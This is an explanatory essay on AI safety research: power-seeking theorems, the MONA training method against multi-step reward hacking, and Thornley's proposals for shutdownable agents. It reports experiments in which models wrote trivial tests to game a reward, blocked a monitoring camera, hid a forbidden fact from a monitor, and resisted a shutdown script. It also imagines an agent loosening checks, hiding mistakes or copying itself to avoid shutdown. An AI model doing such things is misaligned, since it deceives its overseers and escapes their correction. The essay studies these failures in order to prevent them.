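Here V*(s) is the return of the best policy under one of those reward functions, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. Subtracting R(s) removes the part the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

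Suppose an agent can enter either a room it can never leave or a hallway with doors to three such rooms. Each place gives a reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The single room has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The best policy heads for the hallway with probability 0.5 + γ/4. At γ = 0 the probability is 50%, because only the next step counts and the hallway itself is no better than the room. At γ = 0.9 it is 72.5%. As γ approaches 1 it approaches 75%, because the best policy then ends in the best of the four rooms, and three of them are off the hallway. Being switched off resembles the single room, since an agent that is off has no further choices.

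The main theorem covers agents that maximise average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1. If one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways to shuffle its rewards among states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In *Pac-Man*, dying leads to one final screen and living leads to thousands of situations, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

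A second result holds at every γ, but only if each path on one side of a fork has a match on the other side with the same timing. The hallway doesn't meet this condition because it adds a step. Turner and colleagues show that just below γ = 1, the ranking of actions by power is the same as at γ = 1, because power changes smoothly with γ. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents tend to accumulate resources to everyone else's detriment.

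These proofs don't fully describe a trained agent because they assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and a perfect policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the last assumption. It extends the result to any decision-maker whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, because changing such a decision-maker's goal redirects what it does.

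A harder problem is that "most" counts every shuffle equally, and neither designers nor training choose goals by shuffling. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to pick a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner also argues in a later essay on reward that a trained agent may not pursue its reward function. So we can't use the theorem to predict what the billing agent will do. But it does identify an incentive that gets stronger with γ in situations like the fork, which is reason enough to look for training methods that don't reinforce it.

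### How MONA works

Setting γ to 0 would remove the incentive along with most of the agent's usefulness. *MONA*, a method from Google DeepMind, keeps the short horizon but adds a forward-looking judgement to the reward. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", where "myopic" means short-sighted. Each step of training works like this:

1. The agent takes an action a in state s.
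2. The environment returns an immediate reward r(s, a), which is often zero until the task is finished.
3. An overseer, either a person or a model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. This gives the approval, A(s, a).
4. The training algorithm makes the action more or less likely according to r(s, a) + A(s, a) and ignores all later rewards.

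The agent still carries out whole tasks. In the language-model experiments, the researchers let it finish an attempt, split the record into single steps, and ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on them.

Say the billing agent can spend a day in January either improving the test suite or loosening an automatic check. The reviewer doesn't see the danger in loosening the check but finds it odd, so gives it an approval of 0.3, compared with 0.8 for improving the tests. Improving the tests leads to 2 in later rewards, while loosening the check leads to 5 because faulty patches now get through. If training credits each action with its later rewards, without discounting, the totals are 2.8 for improving the tests and 5.3 for loosening the check, and the agent learns to loosen checks. MONA leaves out the later rewards, so the totals are 0.8 and 0.3, and the agent learns to improve the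 tests without the reviewer having to work out what the loosened check was for.

The DeepMind team calls this behaviour multi-step reward hacking. It takes at least two steps, none of which would earn the high return alone. Rating every step doesn't prevent it if later rewards still reinforce earlier steps, because the agent then learns whatever process both looks acceptable and leads to the hack.

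MONA can produce agents that are better than their overseers. If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the resulting agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If it equals the value under the best possible policy, the agent's policy is optimal, for the same reason that an agent with an ideal shaping potential needs to look only one step ahead. But both results define success by the reward function the designer wrote. If that function has a loophole, an agent trained on approval that perfectly predicts that function's rewards will learn to exploit it.

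### What the theorem covers

The central theorem concerns *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could get more reward by controlling that variable directly. In a diagram with an arrow from each event to whatever it affects, the agent has this incentive if a path runs from its action, through the variable, to a reward used to judge that action.

In ordinary training, January's change to the check affects February's code, which affects February's reward, and so on. The agent therefore has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to influence those two rewards and the immediate result of its action, but nothing later.

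That leaves the agent with an incentive to make its action look good to the overseer. The theorem describes what the training objective rewards, so it can't establish what the trained agent wants. It also doesn't rule out a multi-step hack that the agent finds by accident, since an action approved for innocent reasons can also happen to set up a hack. The team considers this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, which seems right, but they can't guarantee that it won't happen.

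Lengthening the horizon isn't a reliable way to improve an agent's performance either and, as with the hazard fork, can make it worse. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead collects a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead collects −91.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, on short Python problems. In step one, the model wrote ten tests for a problem. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. In step two, the model wrote a program, and its main reward was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed. Because the model could already solve such problems, the prompt told it to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training.

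Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the tests also received credit for the program's reward. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. In an interview with Filan (2025) on the AXRP podcast, David Lindner of the DeepMind team described a typical case, in which the task is to write a function that counts something in a list. The model tests only an empty list, then writes a program that always returns zero. Measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. Over ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both agents tried the easy-test strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

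Filan questioned this result because MONA removes the reason to write easy tests without providing a reason to write thorough ones. Trivial tests are still correct, so a grader that checks only correctness should give them full marks. Lindner replied that the model had no particular tendency to write trivial tests, and that the grader probably favored thorough ones without being instructed to. The team never tried a grader that scored only correctness. Lindner thinks a human overseer would also have a vague sense that trivial tests are odd. That is plausible, but the grader's preference for thorough tests may then have contributed to the good programs, along with the short horizon.

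The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so the designer expects one box per attempt. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. An attempt lasts at most 50 steps, so the agent loses at most 0.5 to step penalties, which is always less than it earns from the second box.

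For the approval, the researchers worked out the best policy under a corrected reward, which penalises every box after the first, and used that policy's value function. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the first two rows of this table from the team's released data:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
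| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best small run) | 0% | 11.9% |

In the team's own neural-network trials, one in three ordinary training runs never learned the hack, which was to block the camera. But when the team started MONA from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned this about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. MONA can therefore remove the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

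The team also varied the optimization horizon in the gridworld, and hacking appeared as the horizon grew. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons were safe because the hack took more steps. Designers outside a gridworld won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to assume a low number.

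The approval behind the 0% figure came from an unusually good overseer, a policy that already solved the task properly. Heath also tested the method without such an overseer. He trained two simple classifiers on recorded attempts, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

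An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the second zero is almost no evidence of safety. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had a single run. Longer training could produce competence, hacking, or both. For now, the pilot mainly suggests that a good approval signal is hard to learn.

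### When outcomes leak into the approval

In a third experiment, on simulated loan decisions, a language model given ordinary training learned to encode a forbidden fact in the wording of its summaries without a monitor detecting it. A model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

The team then changed that task's approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and using the reward for that decision in place of a rating of the summary. The hacking came back, because the summary's tone could influence the frozen copy, and a summary that hinted at the forbidden fact led to better-rewarded decisions. The agent's own later rewards still didn't flow back to the first step, but the approval now carried the reward for the later decision there.

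A company might do this by accident. To judge January's patches, it could run a copy of the billing agent through a simulated February and approve the patches that led to the most passing tests. A patch that loosened a check would then get an excellent rating.

The DeepMind team ranks ways to produce approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest method, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This is restrictive, since they may recognise a good plan that they couldn't carry out. The main experiments instead used ratings of how useful an action looked if the *agent* continued the task. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier, and if the overseer waits for the real result and bases approval on it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

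Asking better forecasters can be dangerous. Suppose a prediction market estimates how much reward each action will lead to. Some traders may notice that loosening the check will raise February's score and bid up that action's price, without anyone telling the company why. Filan points out that the danger arises when overseers correctly foresee a good result but not how the agent will get it. They are safe if they miss the later reward completely, or if they see both the reward and the trick behind it. Lindner agrees with the logic but expects the dangerous case to be rare, apart from examples like the market. Filan's other example makes it seem less rare. The agent sets up a company or a program to pursue some target, and the overseer can tell that it will hit the target but not how, as is often true when people delegate work.

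### What the short horizon costs

Training with MONA means giving up strategies whose merits the overseer can't see. The team's example is "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that depended on experts' approval might never have learned it.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks the example overstates the loss. Lee and the commentators didn't dismiss the move once they saw it. Some openings discovered by Go programs do look bad to people, but playing them forward about ten moves often shows why they work. Filan suggests training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal, to see how far it surpasses the amateur. This would measure the loss much better than any of the existing experiments, where the measured reward was faulty, so MONA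 was bound to look good. Lindner is optimistic because judging ideas is easier than inventing them. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent when he wouldn't have come up with it himself.

Mistaken approvals need not be disastrous. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, describes an agent that is booking a restaurant table when its overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu". At the next step, the overseer sees where the agent is and approves going back. The agent wastes a step but still books the table. Shah would also show the overseer each action's immediate result, so that the overseer should catch many such errors at little risk.

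Single-step reward hacking is a bigger problem, because MONA doesn't prevent it. An agent can flatter the overseer or give a persuasive but false account of a patch. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed each test and its expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs, but they could do so only because they knew about the trick, and MONA is meant to reduce the need for this kind of fix.

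Smaller steps give the agent less room for a single-step hack but require more judgements. If the billing agent's step is one edit, the reviewer can review each one quickly but must do so thousands of times. If the step is a month's work, MONA offers no protection, because the agent can loosen the check and benefit from it within one step. A more capable agent can do more in a step of a given size.

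In early 2025, the MONA team advised against using the method for then-current agents, because reward hacking was still easy to notice and fix. Since then, agents have attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how a scorer worked. The attacks make MONA's drawbacks easier to justify, though they don't show that it would have stopped those agents.

### Short training, long goals

A short optimization horizon doesn't guarantee a short goal horizon. Richard Ngo made this objection to short-sighted training in 2020, and *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of such arguments, restates it with an example close to the billing agent. An agent adds features to a company's software one at a time, and a programmer rates each feature by guessing how many users it will bring. To score well, the agent learns to imagine the feature in use and count the users. Training optimizes over only one feature at a time,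 but it produces an agent that picks actions for their effect on long-term growth.

To some extent this is MONA's purpose, since its overseers want the agent to do things that pay off later. The danger is that the agent may care about growth itself rather than about predicting the programmer's forecast of it. During training, the programmer's forecast determines the reward, even when the agent's differs. When the two forecasts agree, training can't distinguish the motivations. After training, an agent that cares about growth could act on its own forecast, including by carrying out plans that no reviewer would have approved.

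Ngo argues that even during training, the best policy might be to manipulate the overseer over many steps. Lindner replies that training is not necessarily likely to find the best policy. It adjusts the agent a little at a time, so the first move towards manipulation would have to look better to the overseer than honest work does. Filan answers with a deliberately silly example in which an agent makes chemicals, and one of them happens to leave the overseer slightly woozy and pleased. The overseer foresees approving of it later and so approves it now, and each slightly stronger version earns slightly more approval. Lindner concedes that this would work, because the overseer's approval now depends on the outcome they imagine. His argument holds up better when overseers judge how an action would help than when they just imagine how satisfied they will be.

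*Non-myopia stories* describes other ways that long-term goals could arise. A goal with no end date may be simpler to learn than one with a deadline, as "collect stamps" is simpler than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today". A language model might also take on the long-term aims of the people whose writing it learned from, much as the boy borrowed his thirty-year career plan from other people's careers.

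Selection between agents could have the same effect. Suppose 100 agents train on daily rewards, and every 50 days the developers replace the worst half with copies of the best half. Agents that give up a little reward today to get more tomorrow would spread, even though the daily training never rewards that trade. Krueger and colleagues found effects like this in small experiments. They also found that a simple Q-learning agent sometimes acted to benefit its later self without any selection between agents. Developers who keep the best of several training runs are also selecting between agents, though weakly.

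Short-horizon training can still leave an agent with long-term goals. It gives no direct support to goals that extend beyond training, and it works against them whenever they reduce immediate approval, but it doesn't affect those that always recommend the approved action. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith concludes that training models to pursue long-term goals makes goals that reach beyond the training episode more likely, even when episodes are short. Far-sighted approval is training of that kind. It removes one source of long-term scheming, reward from later steps, but may strengthen another by teaching the agent to think about distant results. Which effect is larger probably depends on the agent. Removing the reward seems more important for a model that starts with few long-term aims. A model that already has such aims from pretraining could keep them under MONA, as long as they never reduce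 its approval.

The DeepMind team largely accepts this. They write in their discussion of MONA that an agent's goals may differ from its reward, and that an agent might choose a single step that commits its later selves to a plan. Their experiments don't address the problem, because they measure whether an agent hacks the task it trained on. Both language-model tasks also had only two steps. The team had tried more realistic tasks, but at the time struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models.

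That is no longer much of an obstacle, since developers now train agents over 100 turns or more. A direct test would be to train one copy of the billing agent with MONA and another in the ordinary way, then give both some work that they know no reviewer will rate. Each could loosen a check in a way that slightly worsens its results today but makes next month's bug reports easier to close. If the MONA copy does this as often as the other, the short training horizon has not given it a short goal horizon.

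## Making an agent indifferent to how long it runs

MONA limits which later results count toward the training reward, but the trained agent may still care about the distant future, which would give it a reason to keep running. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the billing agent wants invoices to be correct in June and the company decides in March to shut it down, it could hide its mistakes, persuade the owner to reverse the decision, or copy itself to another server.

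Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something they value to do so. Agents may resist shutdown even without a distant goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then told them that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut these rates to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so unclear instructions probably caused much of it.

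### What discounting changes

Suppose the billing agent gets a reward of 1 each day it runs. The company will shut it down tonight unless the agent blocks the shutdown, in which case it runs forever. With a daily discount factor of γ, running from tomorrow on is worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) today. The agent would give up at most that much reward today to block the shutdown, which is 99 at γ = 0.99, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 0.25 at γ = 0.2.

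Thornley describes this as a trade-off between patience and shutdownability. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) similarly compares a single reward for shutdown with the discounted total reward from a state the agent can keep revisiting.

A lower γ reduces how much reward the agent will give up to prevent shutdown, but not to zero. If blocking the shutdown takes one line of code and reduces its reward by 0.01, the agent with γ = 0.2 still does it. That agent would also ignore almost everything beyond the next few days, so it would be useless for a six-month job. And since γ doesn't determine the goal horizon, the trained agent may be more patient than its designer intended.

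### Goals with an end date

A designer could instead try to give the agent a goal that expires. In 2022, Dalrymple proposed a utility function that gives no weight to anything after a set time. The billing agent might care fully about invoices until 30 June and not at all about later ones. It could plan months ahead, but after 30 June it would gain nothing by running. Its preferences would also be time-consistent, because the weights are tied to fixed dates. An agent that always cared about the *next* 30 days would have a new reason to keep running each day.

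An end date limits how long the agent pursues its goal, but it doesn't make the agent indifferent to being shut down earlier. On 1 June, the agent still has a month of invoices to protect, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. On 29 June, it has no reason to avoid a shortcut that will cause problems in July. If it finishes early, it can use the remaining time to make success slightly more certain, like the agent that kept adding safeguards against an outage.

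In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) think that a timer would help, but that there may be no duration both long enough for the agent to be useful and short enough to be safe. A timer set for a six-month job gives a capable agent six months in which to do harm.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing the agent's preference for a longer run. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. The agent should prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, but have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

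With POST, the billing agent prefers a three-month run with more correct invoices to one with fewer, and the same goes for six-month runs. It has no preference between any three-month run and any six-month run, however good or bad they are. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random.

An agent that gives every outcome a single score can't have this pattern of preferences. If a three-month run and a six-month run had equal scores, making the six-month run slightly better would raise its score, and the agent would prefer it. POST therefore requires *incomplete* preferences, in which some pairs of options stay unranked even when one option improves. Thornley gives the example of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate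 chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. Enough raisins in the mint would make this person prefer pistachio, whereas under POST no change is big enough to create a preference between runs of different lengths.

### From indifference to allowing shutdown

Choosing lengths at random sounds as if it would make the agent resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses a length outright, because every action leaves some chance of every length. In one example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend resources on resisting it:

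| Action | Paperclips if the run is short | Paperclips if the run is long | Chance of a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. An agent with POST should compare the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown. The proof that it will do so needs several conditions besides POST:

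- **From trajectories to gambles.** Three consistency conditions, called Negative Dominance, Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness, extend POST to gambles. The agent then has preferences only between gambles that give some chance to exactly the same lengths.
- **No paying for shifts.** If the agent has no preference between some outcomes, it won't pay to make one of them more likely. With the previous step, this implies *Neutrality*: the agent never pays to shift probability from one length to another.
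- **Resistance has a cost.** For every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is better for at least one length and no worse for any other.
- **Maximality.** The agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the rest.

Resisting shutdown almost always uses time, energy or computing power that could go towards the agent's goal. But an agent might resist by accident without using extra resources. For example, a paperclip-making agent might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the best site. If there are several ways to shut the agent down, it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

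Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can earn its owner $1 today, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow if it is still running. Waiting is better unless the agent is shut down before tomorrow. Thornley proves a stronger result, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an action's expected utility for each possible length of run, ignoring how likely the action makes each length. Earning the $1 gives 1 + 1 = 2, and waiting gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

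This proof also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility among runs of the same length, that its preferences are transitive, and that it is indifferent to replacing part of a gamble with an equally good part. Finally, the proof uses the *Ramsey Yardstick*, which puts utilities for runs of different lengths on one scale. The designer sets the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between particular gambles, and can make the agent act as if long runs were, say, twice as likely as short ones.

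The resulting agent behaves as if its actions could not change its chance of shutdown, though its world model may correctly predict that they can. Unlike an agent with a low γ, it can still make long-term investments.

### What neutrality costs

An agent that ignores its influence on shutdown can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn $100 more if it keeps running. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, while honest work makes it 1% likely. The expected totals are $100 for honest work and $3 for theft. A neutral agent still steals, because theft leaves it with more money both if it is shut down early ($2 instead of $1) and if it keeps running ($102 instead of $101), so the threat of shutdown can't deter it. Thornley answers that the company can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. This is a good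 answer if the company can undo the damage from the first theft.

A neutral agent can still avoid accidents that would stop it working. Designers can define "shutdown" as receiving a particular signal. Being hit by a car would then ruin a robot's run without changing the run's length under that definition, so the robot can be neutral and still wait for a gap in traffic.

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they are better off not paying taxes, whether or not they go to jail. Their mistake is ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley, discussing a similar case, replies that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A neutral agent has no comparable preference between long and short runs.

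That reply defends the agent's logic, but the owner may well prefer one run length over another even if the agent doesn't. Thorstad points out that if a longer run lets a neutral agent collect far more coins, the agent still chooses it only about half the time, so the loss can be arbitrarily large. The owner can avoid much of this loss by setting the run's length instead of letting the agent choose it.

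Thorstad also doubts that this drawback is necessary. A dog may prefer to eat what it has found, yet drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes could treat a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thornley's proposal is a safeguard for agents that turn out not to care about those wishes, so its value depends largely on how likely such agents are.

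### A reward for varying the length

To train an agent this way, designers put it through a series of runs in environments that look identical to it. They multiply its ordinary reward by a factor that shrinks when it repeats a length. Thornley and colleagues call this DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". In a small grid where the agent collects coins, the reward for a coin is

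λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.
- i is the number of the current run, counting from 1.
- a is how many earlier runs in the series had the length the agent has now chosen.
- k is the number of lengths available.
- c is the value of the coin.
- m is the largest total value of coins, discounted by γ, that the agent could collect in a run of this length.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two run lengths, short and long. After two long runs, i = 3 and (i − 1)/k = 1. A third long run has a = 2, so the factor is 0.9¹ = 0.9. A short run has a = 0, so the factor is 0.9⁻¹ ≈ 1.11. Ignoring γ, suppose also that the best available coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. Dividing by m makes both worth 1 before the factor applies. The agent would then earn 1.11 for a short run with its best coin, 0.9 for a long run with its best coin, and 0.45 for a long run with a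 coin worth 2.

Over 32 runs in which it always collects the best coin, an agent that always chooses the longer run earns a total reward of about 15.9, while one that chooses lengths at random with equal probability averages about 32.7. Strictly alternating would earn slightly more, 32.9, but the agent would need to know its last choice to do so, so designers have to keep it from remembering or observing its earlier choices. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, the best policy under this reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible in each.

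Calculating m exactly would be difficult for a real job, but a rough estimate may be enough. In experiments without m, where one length's coin was worth up to ten times as much as the other's, agents still varied their choices considerably.

### Results in gridworlds and a language model

Those first experiments used very simple agents, each trained in a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new designs. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B.

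*Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that an agent collects, given the length it chose. *Neutrality* measures how random the choice of length is. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each equally often. A 79–21 split scores about 0.75.

| Agent | Training reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0 |
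| PPO | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DReST | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The gridworld agents trained with DReST were more useful on new grids than those trained with the ordinary reward, although they were less useful on the training grids, at least with PPO (0.89 against 0.95). Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from memorizing the training grids. But the researchers tried 48 combinations of settings for PPO with DReST and only 18 with the ordinary reward, so tuning may explain part of the advantage. Their measure of usefulness also leaves out Thorstad's main complaint, because an agent's score doesn't drop when it chooses a short run over a long one that offers more coins.

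The language model answered multiple-choice prompts instead of navigating. Each prompt described two coins and a button in a few sentences and gave five options, such as pressing the button and collecting the larger coin. The training and test prompts differed mainly in the coins' values. After ordinary training, the model pressed the button and took the larger coin in all 1,000 test prompts. After DReST training, it did so in 436 and took the smaller coin without pressing the button in the rest. The high scores show that training with this reward can make a small model randomize between two answers.

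A further test offered the model a chance to influence the human who would decide when to shut it down. Influencing the human would lower the number of coins the model got at either shutdown time but raise the expected total from 23.5 to 24.5. The ordinary model took the chance in 91% of 100 prompts and the DReST model in 47%. A model that had learned to answer two-option questions at random would take it about as often as the DReST model did.

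In October 2026, the team reported that the order of the options had partly driven the language-model results. When they repeated the work with four larger models, more varied tasks and brief reasoning before each answer, neutrality was 0.65 to 0.88. In a typical test, the model could give up 2 points of its score at either shutdown time to raise the chance of a late shutdown from 35% to 75%. Models trained with DReST did this in 66% to 93% of answers, compared with 86% to 98% after ordinary training.

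When delaying shutdown would raise the expected score only a little, one model's rate of delaying it fell from 71% before training to 45% after. Random answering alone wouldn't bring the rate below 50%, so the model seems to have learned something about shutdown. But a neutral agent would never give anything up to delay shutdown, and these models usually did.

### Is random choice a lack of preference?

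An agent might choose run lengths at random because DReST rewards variety, while still wanting a long run when it gets the chance. Thornley answers that only behaviour matters for safety, so "lacks a preference" can mean "chooses at random". Defining it instead as "sticks with the status quo" fails when there is no obvious status quo.

The definition can't guarantee how the agent will act in other situations. Such a guarantee depends on the condition that an agent won't give up anything to shift probability between outcomes it chooses among at random. Thornley supports this condition with the example of an ice-cream shop that picks each customer's flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. Thornley and colleagues add that an agent that freely flips a coin and then gives something up to bias it is harming itself,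 and that training should remove such behaviour.

This is plausible for a competent agent, but in the October experiments, models chose randomly between lengths when the choice was free, then gave something up for a better chance of the longer one. These models are small and had no training on the second kind of choice, so stronger models might be more consistent. They could also become consistent by developing a firm preference for long runs.

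### Would the preferences stay incomplete?

An agent with incomplete preferences can trade itself into a worse position. Suppose the billing agent has a good six-month run ahead. It might swap this for a three-month run, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for a poor six-month run, which it likes less than the run it started with. An agent that foresaw this might protect itself by ranking all lengths, which would bring back the reason to resist shutdown.

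Thornley replies that the agent can instead stick to a plan, refusing any trade that leaves it worse off than an option it gave up earlier. Some philosophers call this irrational because it makes present choices depend on the past. Thornley answers that the behavior only has to be possible. Like Pitis's shrinking weights, though, such a plan requires a record that survives restarts.

### Copies and successors

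A neutral agent might create other agents simply because they are useful, and those agents might resist shutdown. Thornley argues that the easiest agent to make is an exact copy, which would be neutral too. Making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require training it, and the first agent would then have to find a way to control it. People would also find the creation of such an agent easier to detect than every possible form of resistance, since a neutral agent won't use extra resources to hide what it is doing just to avoid an early shutdown.

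This is less reassuring than it seems, because an agent with internet access could hand work to an existing model that has never had such training. Even exact copies of the agent each need their own shutdown signal. Similarly, programs set up by an agent with an end date could keep running after that date. The billing agent may stop caring on 30 June, but a program it set up in May to chase unpaid invoices could continue into July, like the scripts that some agents left behind in the Hugging Face attack.

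A neutral agent can even have a positive reason to build something that resists shutdown for it. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent expects to earn $2, and a coin toss will decide whether a longer run would bring $3 more. If it would, early shutdown is likely, but the agent can build a robot in advance that will usually prevent it. The agent builds the robot because a larger share of long runs then earn the extra $3, which raises their average from $2.50 to $3.33, while short runs still earn $2.

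Thornley replies that the agent can do this only by committing itself before the coin lands, because once it knows the result, resisting only leaves it worse off. Committing also costs money. If both run lengths count equally, the agent won't build a robot that costs more than about $0.42 regardless of how the run ends. A cheaper robot would still be worth building, so people would have to notice it or make it more expensive.
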